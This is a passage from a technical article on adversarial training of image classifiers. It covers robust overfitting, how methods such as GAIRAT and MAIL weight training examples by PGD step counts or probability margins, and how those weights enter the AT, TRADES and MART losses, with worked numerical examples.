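Neither smoother learning-rate schedules nor wider networks prevented the fall in robust accuracy, though wider networks were more robust overall. No standard remedy, such as stronger weight decay or blending pairs of images, beat early stopping, which keeps the best checkpoint. Only early stopping combined with 500,000 extra images did significantly better. AT with early stopping reached 57.7% robust accuracy under the attack that Zhang and colleagues had used to evaluate TRADES, compared with their reported 56.6% for TRADES. Any gain from weighting should therefore be measured against an early-stopped baseline.

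The GAIRAT paper attributes robust overfitting to the growing share of adversarial examples that the network already classifies correctly. Once these are the majority, training mostly reinforces what the network has learned and does little to correct the few remaining failures. AT's cross-entropy loss already gives failures larger gradients, which limits this effect but does not rule it out. For an image with a true-class probability of 0.90 under attack, the gradient on the true-class logit has magnitude 0.10, compared with 0.90 for a failing image with a probability of 0.10. Nine of the correctly classified images are therefore enough to match one failure if their gradients all point the same way.

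GAIRAT's remedy is to shrink the weights of guarded examples after a burn-in of 30 epochs. On the ResNet-18, this lowered the error on adversarial test images and raised it on adversarial training images. On a WideResNet-32-10 under twenty-step PGD, AT's accuracy fell by 5.2 percentage points between its best and last checkpoints, and GAIRAT's fell by 4.1. GAIRAT also had higher accuracy than AT at the best checkpoint (57.81% versus 51.96%), so early stopping does not explain its advantage under this attack.

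The link to capacity is weaker. In the paper's tests, a small eight-layer network overfitted less than the ResNet-18, although a shortage of capacity should have hurt the smaller network more. The higher training error is also odd if weighting redirects capacity towards the examples the network gets wrong. It looks more like the effect of a regulariser, which stops the network from fitting its training set so closely.

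### Rival explanations

*Does Order Matter* (2026) still calls robust generalisation a persistent challenge. The competing explanations of robust overfitting imply opposite choices about which examples to weight more heavily.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, also attribute robust overfitting to easy examples. They trained a network similar to the ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255 and left out images according to their adversarial loss. Removing certain small-loss images eliminated robust overfitting, but it persisted when they removed large-loss images at epoch 100, just before it would normally begin. Most of the harm came from images whose loss had become small after the learning rate dropped, which fits GAIRAT's curves of κ.

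Yet they did the opposite of GAIRAT and raised the loss of easy examples to a minimum of 1.5, because discarding images wastes data. One version weights each easy example by 1.5 divided by its loss, so an example with a loss of 0.15 gets a weight of 10. Examples with a loss above 1.5 keep a weight of 1. Under twenty-step PGD, this nearly eliminated overfitting, with 56.90% robust accuracy at the best checkpoint and 56.87% at the last. Under AutoAttack, however, the best checkpoint scored 28.12%, against 47.99% for AT. A second version perturbs the network's parameters to make the easy examples harder. It reached 50.70% under AutoAttack, with almost no later decline.

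Yu and colleagues also tried reducing the loss of the easy examples, but overfitting continued and robustness fell. Their method resembles GAIRAT's, although GAIRAT selects examples by κ and uses a different weight function. Their result is hard to reconcile with the removal experiment, since removing an example is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. The experiments do show that closing the gap between the best and last checkpoints does not guarantee a robust model. If easy examples do harm because the attack on them has become too weak, increasing their perturbation radius would address the cause more directly than reweighting their loss.

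Another explanation is that hard examples cause the overfitting. Training demands full confidence in one class, but an image close to the decision boundary may not justify that confidence everywhere in its ball. According to *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, the network eventually memorises these unsuitable labels and loses robustness on test data. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues something similar and suggests that the same noise may partly explain why robust models need to be large. If this explanation is right, extra weight on the hardest examples would make the network lose robustness sooner. Penalising departures from a running average of the network's past predictions did reduce overfitting. AT's robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.74% to 41.84% without the penalty, and from 50.59% to 49.62% with it. But removing large-loss images should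 also have helped, and Yu and colleagues found that it didn't.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) examines which features the network learns rather than which images it learns from. Some features belong to one class, while others, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, are shared. A wheel helps to distinguish a truck from a frog, but it also raises the logit for "car". Early in training, both kinds of feature reduce the loss. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by ignoring wheels, which lowers the "car" logit, but it then loses evidence that would have helped it withstand attacks on new images.

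To measure how much classes share features, Wei and colleagues recorded how much each last-layer feature contributed to the true class's logit on adversarial test images. They averaged these contributions by class and added up the positive similarities between classes. At ε = 8/255, the total rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint, then fell to 9.0 at the end of training. Robust accuracy at these checkpoints was 36.9%, 47.8% and 42.5%. At ε = 2/255, where there is little robust overfitting, the total hardly changed between the most robust and last checkpoints. Training the network to match another network's softer predictions preserved the shared features and prevented most of the overfitting.

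The two quantities are correlated, but this does not prove that one causes the other. The paper also proves, for a simplified linear model with three classes, that adversarial training above a certain radius gives shared features zero weight, even though a positive weight would make the classifier more robust. Softer labels raise that threshold.

On this account, multiplying an example's loss doesn't remove the incentive to drop a shared feature, because dropping it still lowers the weighted loss. Smaller weights on easy examples might slow the loss of shared features, but the paper did not test that. The case for changing the radius is clearer, since the threshold in the proof is a radius. Wei and colleagues also suggest customising training for each example or class according to the features that classes share.

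Two other explanations give weighting no special role. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) treats training as a game in which the drop in the learning rate makes the trainer too strong for the attacker, and it restores the balance by adjusting either side. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) traces robust overfitting to the min-max objective itself. It proposes an alternative in which the attacker aims directly for the probable misclassification and the trainer uses a separate loss. Robust overfitting disappears in the paper's tests of this method. If that explanation is right, weighting the usual cross-entropy loss would not remove the cause.

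### The blocking effect

Many older methods also concentrate on difficult examples. In a support vector machine, a classifier that seeks the widest gap between two classes, only points near or beyond the edge of the gap influence the boundary. AdaBoost trains a series of classifiers and gives more weight to examples that the earlier ones got wrong. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by a power of 1 − p_y(x), where p_y(x) is the probability the model assigns to the true class. With an exponent of 2, a common choice, an example keeps 1% of its loss when that probability is 0.90 and 64% when it is 0.20.

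These methods all judge difficulty from the model's errors or losses. The GAIRAT paper argues that this works less well in adversarial training because of a "blocking effect". The attack tries to increase the loss while training reduces it, so the remaining losses should be less useful for separating important examples from unimportant ones. GAIRAT therefore ranks examples by κ.

Measurements point against the argument, which implies that adversarial losses should bunch together or rank examples unreliably. Yu and colleagues found mainly small losses when training with a small radius, but a wide spread of small and large losses at the radii where robust overfitting occurs. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, the order of training images by adversarial loss was much the same for two networks trained from different random starts. The rank correlation (Kendall's coefficient)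 was 0.85, so about 92.5% of all pairs of images were in the same order for both networks.

Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, examined the gap between the true class's logit and the highest logit among the other classes on adversarial training images. Under AT, the gaps formed two peaks, one for easy images and one for hard images, which did not happen under ordinary training. Under GAIRAT and similar methods, the gaps formed a single sharp peak near zero, so the weighting meant to undo the blocking effect left the examples harder to tell apart.

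The case for using κ instead of the loss also has a logical problem. GAIRAT's own curves show that as a network learns to prevent large losses, it also learns to withstand more PGD steps. If training makes the loss less informative, it should do the same to κ, the number of steps needed to make the network misclassify an image. κ also can't distinguish between images that survive all ten steps. Wang, Liu and colleagues replaced κ with margins computed from the network's probabilities, sometimes on the adversarial example itself, but these margins come from the same outputs as the loss.

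A weaker version of the argument still holds. Cross-entropy may rank examples well but still give vulnerable ones too little influence. It may also give too much influence to images with unsuitable labels. Either problem is a reason to try weights, but experiments have to determine how large the weights should be and which examples should receive them.

### Natural accuracy against robust accuracy

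Adversarial training usually lowers natural accuracy in exchange for robustness, and TRADES makes this trade-off explicit through β. An earlier method, friendly adversarial training (FAT), reduces the loss of natural accuracy by stopping each attack soon after it succeeds. The GAIRAT paper aims for more robustness at the same natural accuracy, and also combines GAIRAT with FAT. It reports these results for a WideResNet-32-10 at the best checkpoint.

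| Method | Natural accuracy | Twenty-step PGD | PGD with five restarts of 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 86.92% | 51.96% | 51.28% |
| FAT | 89.16% | 51.24% | 46.14% |
| GAIRAT | 85.75% | 57.81% | 55.61% |
| GAIRAT with FAT | 88.59% | 56.21% | 53.50% |

The combined method beats AT in every column, and the paper conjectures from such results that the trade-off between robustness and natural accuracy is not inevitable. Within GAIRAT, though, much of the trade-off remains. Steeper weights made a ResNet-18 more robust under PGD but lowered its natural accuracy more, while a longer burn-in reduced both effects. On SVHN, weighting improved both robust and natural accuracy, but AT was overfitting on natural images as well in that case.

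The case for unequal weighting also depends on using PGD to measure robustness. The GAIRAT team also tested ResNet-18 models with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the gap between logits instead of the cross-entropy, and the accuracy of both AT and GAIRAT fell to around 40%. Against that attack, GAIRAT showed no clear gain in robustness to offset its small loss of natural accuracy.

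## How is an example's distance from misclassification measured?

Weighting methods use four numbers to estimate how close a model is to misclassifying an image. The length of the shortest successful perturbation measures this distance directly, in pixel values. The other three are substitutes that take less computation: the number of PGD steps κ, the probability margin, and d_std, the spread of the class probabilities around that of the true class.

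| Measure | Formula | Cost per training image |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest successful perturbation | The smallest ‖δ‖∞ for which the model misclassifies x + δ | Intractable to compute exactly; an estimate takes a PGD run and a line search |
| Least PGD steps, κ | How many of the points x(0) to x(9) on a ten-step attack the model classifies correctly | Nothing beyond the attack that training runs anyway |
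| Probability margin | p_y − max over k ≠ y of p_k, taken at x or at x' | At most one extra evaluation of the network |
| d_std | √( Σ_k (p_k(x) − p_y(x))² / n ), with n classes | At most one extra evaluation of the network |

### The shortest successful perturbation

If this distance is 5/255 for an image, no attack with a smaller radius can succeed on it, and a perfect attack with a larger radius always will. *MMA Training* sets the distance to zero for every image the model misclassifies, so it does not distinguish slight mistakes from bad ones.

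Finding the exact value would mean ruling out every shorter perturbation. *MMA Training* approximates it instead:

1. Run PGD on the image with some initial radius.
2. Draw a line from the image through the point that PGD reached.
3. If the model still classifies that point correctly, search farther out along the line, up to a maximum length. Otherwise, search between the image and the point.
4. Halve the search interval repeatedly to locate the place where the prediction changes.

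Suppose PGD at 8/255 changes the predicted class of image B, the cat. Halving the line between the original and perturbed images four times then locates the point where the prediction changes to within half a pixel level. Each halving requires one evaluation of the network. The method stores the distance to that point and uses it as the initial radius the next time it trains on the image.

The estimate can be too long because PGD may miss a shorter perturbation in another direction. It can also be too short because, to get smoother gradients, *MMA Training* looks for the point where the true class's score equals the combined score of all the others, which is where the true class's probability falls to one half. Image B's true class starts at a probability of 0.45, so the image is already past that point even though the model classifies it correctly.

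How well the search works also depends on the network. When MMA training used only examples at the estimated boundary, the loss became so flat around each image that it was hard to find good directions with PGD. Adding the ordinary loss on natural images made the loss around each image steeper and improved the trained model.

Measured distances vary widely within one training set. The MMA team trained a CIFAR-10 network using AT with a Euclidean radius of 2.5, then used a 1,000-step attack to estimate how far 500 random training images were from the decision boundary. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images were within 0.05 of the boundary, while some were more than 2.5 away.

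### Counting PGD steps

The GAIRAT paper approximates an image's distance from misclassification by κ × s, where κ is a count of PGD steps and s is the step size. The attack starts at the natural image and checks the prediction before each step, adding one to κ whenever the prediction is correct. The check needs no extra forward pass because PGD already evaluates the network at that point to compute the gradient.

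With s = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, the product κ × s is meaningful only up to κ = 4, where it equals ε. An image with κ = 3 has a misclassified copy within 6/255, so κ × s is an upper bound on its distance from misclassification. The bound is coarse because each step moves almost every pixel value by the full 2/255, even if a smaller shift would be enough. For example, images 0.3/255 and 1.9/255 from the boundary can both have κ = 1.

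After four steps in one direction, a pixel value is at the edge of the ball and can move again only if its gradient changes sign. Later steps therefore change which values are raised and which are lowered, without taking the attack any farther from the image. For κ = 9 the formula gives a distance of 18/255, although the attack never left a ball of radius 8/255. Values of κ from 5 to 10 show how long PGD took to find a combination of changes that causes misclassification, which may be related to vulnerability but isn't a distance. A random starting point would further weaken the link between κ and distance.

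The top value, κ = 10, can also group vulnerable images with safe ones. The last check comes before the tenth step, so an image that the model misclassifies only at x(10), the adversarial example it then trains on, gets the same κ as an image it would still classify correctly after a hundred steps. On CIFAR-10, Wang, Liu and colleagues found that most images with κ = 10 were safe but a small share were vulnerable. A method that weights images by κ would give these vulnerable images the lowest weights.

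They also showed that κ depends on the attack. On one image, a fifty-step PGD run made almost no progress after the 14th step and never changed the prediction, so κ was 50 and the image looked very robust. A better attack succeeded on the 15th step (the caption to their plot gives 14). It used momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, and it tried several sizes for each step and kept the one that raised the loss most.

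This image shows that κ can be high because the search failed, but one image cannot show how often PGD stalls like this. The two step counts also aren't directly comparable, because the better attack took steps of 4/255 to 6/255. Wang, Liu and colleagues point out that counting the better attack's steps would not fix the measure, because those steps differ in length and the count would still depend on the path.

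κ can also mismeasure distance in TRADES, where the GAIRAT paper's version counts steps along the KL attack. This attack may move a misclassified image like C towards copies that the model classifies correctly. Each such copy adds one to κ, so an image that the model gets wrong without any perturbation could get a high score.

The GAIRAT paper supports κ with plots of a robust ResNet-18's outputs for 1,000 training images per class. The plots reduce the ten logits to two dimensions and colour each image by κ. Images with low κ generally lie near the border between two classes. But the plots show distance between outputs, so they are evidence that κ roughly agrees with the logits and don't test whether it agrees with distance in pixels.

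### Probability margins

The probability margin avoids the coarseness of κ because it varies continuously. Wang, Liu and colleagues define three versions. The natural margin uses the probabilities on x, and the adversarial margin uses those on x'. The third, which they tested least, is the drop in the true class's probability between x and the point that the attack reaches after κ steps:

difference margin = p_y(x) − p_y(x(κ))

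They treat a small value of any of the three measures as a sign of vulnerability. For the difference margin, this fails on the most robust images. If an image's true-class probability falls only from 0.99 to 0.98 during the attack, its difference margin is 0.01, almost the same as the zero given to an image that the model misclassifies from the start. The formula contains κ, so the difference margin also depends on the attack's path.

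The adversarial margin also depends on the attack, but only on its final point. In the stalled PGD run, that point was still classified correctly, so the adversarial margin would have been positive. Only the natural margin needs no attack, so it is available before the attack begins, when a radius-weighting method has to choose each image's radius.

Wang, Liu and colleagues weighted the loss of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by the natural margin and by the adversarial margin, and got similar results. Under AutoAttack, the adversarial margin gave 44.10% robust accuracy with AT and 50.60% with TRADES, compared with 44.25% and 49.52% for the natural margin. Weights based on κ did worse, at 36.32% and 44.40%, but they also used a different weight function, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole gap.

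Margins describe the network's confidence, which can change while every example's distance to the decision boundary stays the same. Doubling all of a network's logits makes its probabilities more extreme but doesn't change its predictions or move the decision boundary. The margins of the three invented images change as follows.

| Image | Natural margin | Natural margin with doubled logits | Adversarial margin |
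|---|---|---|---|
| A (ship) | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| B (cat) | 0.05 | 0.12 | −0.50 |
| C (deer) | −0.40 | −0.79 | −0.80 |

A weighting rule with fixed settings would treat the same images differently if the network became more confident, because the margin between the probabilities of the true class and its closest rival would change. Doubling the logits can even reverse the order of two images. If one image has probabilities of 0.59 for the true class and 0.39 for its rival, and another has 0.30 and 0.14, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other classes, their margins are 0.20 and 0.16. After doubling, the margins are 0.39 and 0.47. The margin is therefore sensitive to calibration, which is how well a network's predicted probabilities match how often its predictions are correct.

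Multiplying all logits by the same positive number doesn't change how examples rank by logit gap, z_y − max over k ≠ y of z_k. Wang, Liu and colleagues still prefer probabilities, because logit gaps may be on a different scale for each class. In their test with TRADES, accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.60% with probability margins and 49.20% with logit gaps. Part of that difference may come from the weight function, whose settings suit numbers between −1 and 1, the range of probability margins.

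In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence that an image's margin, the gap between its two highest logits, indicates its distance from misclassification. They compared the margins of 10,000 test images with the distances at which the model's predictions change. They estimated these distances with FAB, an attack that searches for the smallest successful change without limiting its radius. To check these estimates, they calculated the share of images that were correctly classified and had distances above 8/255. On CIFAR-10, this share differed from AutoAttack's robust accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on average.

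The table gives Kendall's rank correlation for four of their CIFAR-10 models. The last column shows how many images a logit-gap threshold flags by mistake when it catches 95% of the images whose prediction can change within 8/255.

| Model | Network | Rank correlation | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | ResNet-18 | 0.75 | 23% |
| TRADES | ResNet-18 | 0.74 | 31% |
| MART | ResNet-18 | 0.68 | 30% |
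| MMA | WideResNet-28-4 | 0.28 | 83% |

A correlation of 0.75 means that the logit gap orders about 88% of image pairs correctly. For the MMA model, it orders only about 64% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the other robust models that Ngnawé and colleagues examined had correlations above 0.7, regardless of how robust they were.

Ngnawé and colleagues prove that the logit gap can separate robust from vulnerable images perfectly at every radius only if it ranks all images in the same order as distance does. Suppose image 1 is closer to the boundary than image 2 but has the larger gap. At a radius between their distances, image 1 is vulnerable and image 2 is not, so no threshold on the gap can classify both correctly. This can happen even in a smooth network. If the network's outputs change slowly, a large gap guarantees some minimum distance, but an image with a small gap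 can still be far from the boundary.

The MMA result suggests a risk for methods that vary the radius. The only other model with a weak correlation, 0.43, was also trained with a method that tries to increase distances directly. If such training weakens the link between confidence and distance, training a network with margin-based radii might make its margins a less reliable measure of distance. Ngnawé and colleagues did not test such a network. They found that the MMA network's internal features still held information about distance. A small second network, trained on 5,000 training images to predict distance from those features, raised the correlation to 0.57.

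These correlations support using margins on AT, TRADES and MART models, with some reservations. They come from test images and fully trained networks, whereas weighting is applied to training images during training. They also use logit margins rather than probability margins. Ngnawé and colleagues measure the distance to any change of prediction, so a misclassified image can have a large positive distance even though its probability margin is negative.

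### The spread around the true class

The margin depends only on the true class and its strongest rival. Fakorede and colleagues also propose d_std, which uses every class. It resembles a standard deviation but measures the spread around the true class's probability instead of the mean. They interpret a low value as a sign that the model has low confidence in the true class and is likely to misclassify the example.

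The three images rank in the expected order, with scores of 0.84 for A, 0.39 for B and 0.20 for C. The measure can also distinguish images that have the same margin. B has a margin of 0.05 because one other class has nearly the same probability as "cat". An image with 0.15 on the true class, 0.10 on the runner-up and about 0.09 on each of the others has the same margin, but a d_std of only 0.05.

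The order breaks down for confident mistakes. Squaring the differences removes their sign, so d_std cannot tell whether the true class is far above the others or far below one of them. Multiplying out the formula shows this more clearly:

d_std² = p_y² + (Σ_k p_k² − 2p_y) / n

When p_y is zero, only the sum of squares remains, and it grows as the model concentrates its probability on one wrong class. With ten classes, d_std is 0.11 if the nine wrong classes share the probability equally and 0.32 if one of them has all the probability. A model that gives every class a probability of 0.10 favors no class, yet its d_std is 0.

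| Prediction on the natural image | True class | Top rival | d_std |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Hesitant but correct | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Image C, wrong | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Undecided | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

By this measure, the confident mistake is the safest of the four, and a rule that gives larger radii to higher scores would give it the largest radius. The probability margin ranks it last, at −1. How much the flaw matters depends on how many training images the model confidently misclassifies, which could include those with incorrect labels. Since d_std takes as much computation as the natural margin, its only advantage is the information about the other classes.

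### Difficulty across several attacks

The stalled PGD run suggests averaging over attacks, so that a single failed search has less influence. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, define an image's difficulty in this way, as its expected cost over a family of attacks:

difficulty(x) = the average over attacks A of cost(x, A)

One measure is the number of steps, queries or seconds an attack needs to succeed. Xu and colleagues studied attacks that make an object detector miss a pedestrian. They ran PGD and a second gradient-based attack, TOG, for up to 500 steps and recorded when each first succeeded. Of the fifth of images that were hardest for one attack, 71% were also among the hardest fifth for the other on one dataset, and 80% on a second, compared with 20% expected by chance. Difficulty therefore depends partly on the image and the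 model, at least for these two gradient-based attacks.

An average still isn't ideal for measuring robustness, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. If PGD needs 50 steps and a better attack needs 15, the average of 32.5 hides the weakness, and the minimum would be more informative. Running several attacks on every training image would also multiply the computation needed for adversarial training.

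To avoid running any attack, Xu and colleagues estimate difficulty from the shape of the detector's output around the unperturbed image. Let g be the logarithm of the detector's confidence divided by its detection threshold, so that the pedestrian disappears when g reaches zero. Let b be the slope of g in the direction of steepest descent, and c its curvature in that direction. The estimated distance to zero is

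2g / (b + √(b² − 2cg))

If the curvature is zero, the estimate reduces to g/b, the height divided by the slope. Unlike the probability margin, it accounts for how quickly confidence falls as the image changes. Its Spearman rank correlation with the number of steps PGD needed was 0.98 on one dataset and 0.92 on the other. For TOG it was 0.61 and 0.70.

PGD's step count may also indicate distance better in this setting than κ does on CIFAR-10. The step size was 0.005 and the radius was 2.0 in the Euclidean norm. If each step were that long, an attack moving in a straight line would take 400 steps to reach the edge, compared with four on CIFAR-10.

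The estimate needs one gradient and one Hessian-vector product, which gives the curvature in a single direction. This takes little computation compared with a ten-step attack. Xu and colleagues used the estimate to give harder images more attack steps, which raised PGD's success rate by up to 5.78 percentage points over assigning the same step budgets at random. They did not use it to weight training examples, and a classifier's boundary between ten classes may be harder to approximate than a single detection threshold.

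## How does loss weighting work in each of the three methods?

Loss weighting multiplies an example's loss, or one term of it, by a number that grows as the model comes closer to misclassifying the example. The weight affects only the optimiser's update to the network. The attack on each example stays the same, because multiplying a loss by a positive constant doesn't move the point where it is highest.

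Two families of weights, GAIRAT and MAIL, apply to all three base methods. GAIRAT computes its weights from κ, the number of PGD steps needed for misclassification. MAIL (margin-aware instance reweighting learning), which Wang, Liu and colleagues proposed, uses the probability margin. GAIRAT and MAIL weight the same term in AT but different terms in TRADES and MART.

| Base method | GAIRAT version puts the weight on | MAIL version puts the weight on |
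|---|---|---|
| AT | Cross-entropy on x' | Cross-entropy on x' |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy on x | KL term |
| MART | First half of the boosted cross-entropy | Whole boosted cross-entropy |

### From distance to weight

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* turns κ into a raw weight with this function, where K is the number of attack steps and λ is an adjustable constant:

w = ½ · (1 + tanh(λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K)))

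The hyperbolic tangent ranges from −1 to 1, so w ranges from 0 to 1. With ten attack steps, w falls steeply as κ increases through 5 + λ, where w equals one half. The table also includes a linear function tested in the paper.

| κ | λ = 0 | λ = −1 | Linear, 1 − κ/11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.55 |
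| 6 | 0.119 | 0.018 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.0025 | 0.0003 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.000006 | 0.09 |

As λ grows, every weight approaches 1 and GAIRAT becomes AT. The paper describes the function as a heuristic and does not determine which function is best. In its ResNet-18 experiments, the tanh curve gave more robustness under PGD than the linear curve or a sigmoid, which at λ = 0 is the tanh curve at half the steepness. All three lowered natural accuracy by a similar amount.

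The GAIRAT paper requires that weights never increase with distance from the boundary, but only for images the model classifies correctly. The images it misclassifies without any perturbation may include outliers far on the wrong side of the boundary, which a method could reasonably discard. GAIRAT doesn't look for outliers, so every misclassified image has κ = 0 and gets the highest weight.

MAIL's raw weight is

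w = sigmoid(−slope · (margin − bias)), where sigmoid(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

MAIL uses the same type of curve as GAIRAT, because ½ · (1 + tanh u) equals sigmoid(2u). The two methods differ in the curve's input and steepness. MAIL normally uses the margin on the adversarial example as input. Its slope is 10 and its bias is −0.5 for AT, while TRADES and MART use a slope of 2 and a bias of 0.

### One training batch

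Both methods process a batch in the same way:

1. Draw a batch of m images. MAIL uses 128.
2. Run ten-step PGD on every image with the same radius, 8/255. GAIRAT counts κ during the attack.
3. Compute each image's raw weight from κ or from the margin on x'.
4. Divide each raw weight by the batch total and multiply by m, so that the weights average 1. Call the result ω. During burn-in, set every ω to 1 instead.
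5. Multiply the chosen loss term by ω, average over the batch and update the network.

(GAIRAT's published algorithm omits the multiplication by m and sums the losses instead of averaging them, which comes to the same thing for AT.)

Normalisation keeps the average weight equal to that of unweighted training. It also makes an image's weight depend on the rest of its batch. Suppose a batch of 128 contains 127 images like the easy ship A and one like the misclassified deer C. With MAIL's settings for AT, the deer's weight would be about 122, so almost the whole update would come from that image. With the settings for TRADES, the deer's weight would be 2.3.

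The burn-in exists because an untrained network's κ values and margins are poor indicators of which examples are vulnerable. It usually ends when the learning rate first drops, which is after epoch 30 in GAIRAT's ResNet-18 runs, epoch 60 in its WideResNet-32-10 runs and epoch 74 in MAIL. Weighting therefore applies only later in training, when robust overfitting normally begins.

The invented images A, B and C have adversarial margins of 0.30, −0.50 and −0.80. Image A survives all ten steps, so its κ is 10, and image C's κ is 0. Suppose image B, the cat, survives two checks. If the three made up a batch, their normalised weights would be as follows.

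| Image | GAIRAT, λ = 0 | MAIL, settings for AT | MAIL, settings for TRADES and MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ship) | 0.00007 | 0.0007 | 0.55 |
| B (cat) | 1.50 | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| C (deer) | 1.50 | 1.97 | 1.30 |

GAIRAT and the AT version of MAIL give A almost no weight. GAIRAT gives B and C about the same weight because its curve is flat for small κ, while MAIL gives C almost twice B's weight. The gentler settings give A about half the average weight. Under those settings, no image can have more than about 7.4 times the weight of another, because the margin always lies between −1 and 1.

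### AT: the weight multiplies the adversarial loss

The weighted AT loss for one example is

−ω · log p_y(x')

Even without weights, AT produces larger gradients on examples the model gets wrong. The gradients on the true-class logits of A, B and C have magnitudes of 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95, so A contributes 19% of the total, B 37% and C 44%. Weighting multiplies each example's gradient by its weight. With MAIL's weights, A contributes about 0.01%, B 31% and C 69%.

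With its AT settings, MAIL gives the most weight to examples that the attack has carried far across the decision boundary, although it is meant to favour those near the boundary. The raw weight is one half at an adversarial margin of −0.5, where the strongest wrong class leads the true class by 50 percentage points. It falls to 0.018 at a margin of −0.1, where the attack only just flips the image, and to less than 0.007 for images that survive the attack. This weighting fits MAIL's aim only if the natural versions of the heavily weighted examples were close to the boundary or on the wrong side.

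A may not stay discarded. The method recomputes the weights whenever it draws an image, so if the network starts to fail on A, the margin drops and A's weight rises again. But the loss does almost nothing to prevent that failure.

With this placement and λ = 0, GAIRAT's accuracy under twenty-step PGD was nearly six percentage points higher than AT's on a WideResNet-32-10. Its best checkpoints came at about epoch 90, roughly 30 epochs after the burn-in ended. A network can therefore spend a third of its training giving little weight to easy images and still resist PGD well, though it may not resist other attacks equally well.

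### TRADES: the natural loss or the KL term

TRADES has separate terms for accuracy on x and consistency between x and x', and the two families weight different ones:

GAIR-TRADES: −ω · log p_y(x) + β · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x'))

MAIL-TRADES: −log p_y(x) + β · ω · KL(p(x') ‖ p(x))

(Wang, Liu and colleagues write the two distributions in the opposite order from TRADES. The calculations below keep the TRADES order for both methods.)

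The GAIRAT paper weights the natural loss in TRADES, on the grounds that the TRADES attack doesn't use the label, so what the network learns from an adversarial example x' depends heavily on its prediction for the natural example. Weighting the natural loss should make that prediction, and hence the target for x', more accurate on vulnerable images. MAIL instead weights the term that directly trains the network to resist perturbations.

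When the network misclassifies an image, as it does the deer, a larger weight on the cross-entropy strengthens the push towards the correct label, but a larger weight on the KL term strengthens the push towards a wrong prediction that is stable under perturbation. In TRADES with β = 6, the cross-entropy pushes the natural image's deer logit up with a force of 0.80, while the KL term pushes it down with a force of 1.42. A weight of 1.50 on the cross-entropy, as in GAIR-TRADES, raises the upward force to 1.20. A weight of 1.30 on the KL term, as in MAIL-TRADES, raises the downward force to 1.84. Wang, Liu and colleagues set β to 5, which reduces the downward force to 1.54, still more than in TRADES.

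For the easy ship, GAIR-TRADES removes almost all the natural loss but keeps the KL term at full strength. The network still learns to give x and x' the same prediction, but the image's label barely pushes that prediction toward "ship". MAIL-TRADES keeps the full natural loss and 55% of the KL term. Both methods still train on the image, whereas the weighted versions of AT nearly drop it.

As printed, the GAIR-TRADES algorithm normalises the weights on the natural loss to add up to 1 but sums the KL terms over the whole batch. With a batch of 128 images, this would make the KL penalty 128 times as strong relative to the natural loss as in TRADES. The reported experiments probably averaged the KL terms instead, since the paper describes β = 6 as the same setting for both methods.

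In those experiments, a WideResNet-34-10 trained for 100 epochs, with a burn-in of 75 epochs and λ = −1. The stronger attack in the last column runs 40-step PGD five times from random starts.

| Method and checkpoint | Natural accuracy | Twenty-step PGD | PGD with five restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, best | 84.88% | 56.43% | 54.33% |
| GAIR-TRADES, best | 86.99% | 63.32% | 56.77% |
| TRADES, last | 85.66% | 53.31% | 50.11% |
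| GAIR-TRADES, last | 86.86% | 60.65% | 52.70% |

The higher natural accuracy is consistent with where the weight is placed in the loss. At the best checkpoint, the weighted model's robust accuracy is 6.9 percentage points higher under twenty-step PGD but only 2.4 points higher under the longer attack, so much of the apparent gain comes from images that withstood the shorter attack but not the longer one.

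The GAIRAT paper doesn't always keep the weight off the KL term. For training with 500,000 extra images, it splits the penalty between two adversarial copies of each image:

−log p_y(x) + β · [ω · KL on a PGD example + (1 − ω) · KL on a Carlini–Wagner example]

The Carlini–Wagner attack works on the gap between logits. Here ω determines which attack's example the network learns from and leaves the total strength of the penalty roughly unchanged. The network learns mainly from PGD examples of vulnerable images and Carlini–Wagner examples of images that resist PGD. An image like A, which the AT version would discard, keeps its full influence, but mainly through its Carlini–Wagner example.

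No published comparison of GAIR-TRADES and MAIL-TRADES isolates the effect of which loss term is weighted. Wang, Liu and colleagues used GAIR-TRADES to represent κ when they compared κ with the margin on TRADES, so the distance measure, the weight function and the weighted term all differed between the two methods.

### MART: a second weight beside 1 − p_y(x)

MART already multiplies its KL term by 1 − p_y(x). Neither GAIR-MART nor MAIL-MART changes that factor. Both add ω to the boosted cross-entropy, but GAIR-MART applies it to only one of the two logarithms:

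GAIR-MART: −ω · log p_y(x') − log(1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x')) + β · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL

MAIL-MART: ω · [−log p_y(x') − log(1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x'))] + β · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL

(MAIL-MART's printed algorithm has an extra minus sign before the boosted cross-entropy. This must be a misprint, since it would train the network to make that loss larger.)

With β = 6 and weights that average 1, the losses for the three images are as follows.

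| Image | MART | GAIR-MART | MAIL-MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.01 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| B | 3.48 | 4.28 | 3.88 |
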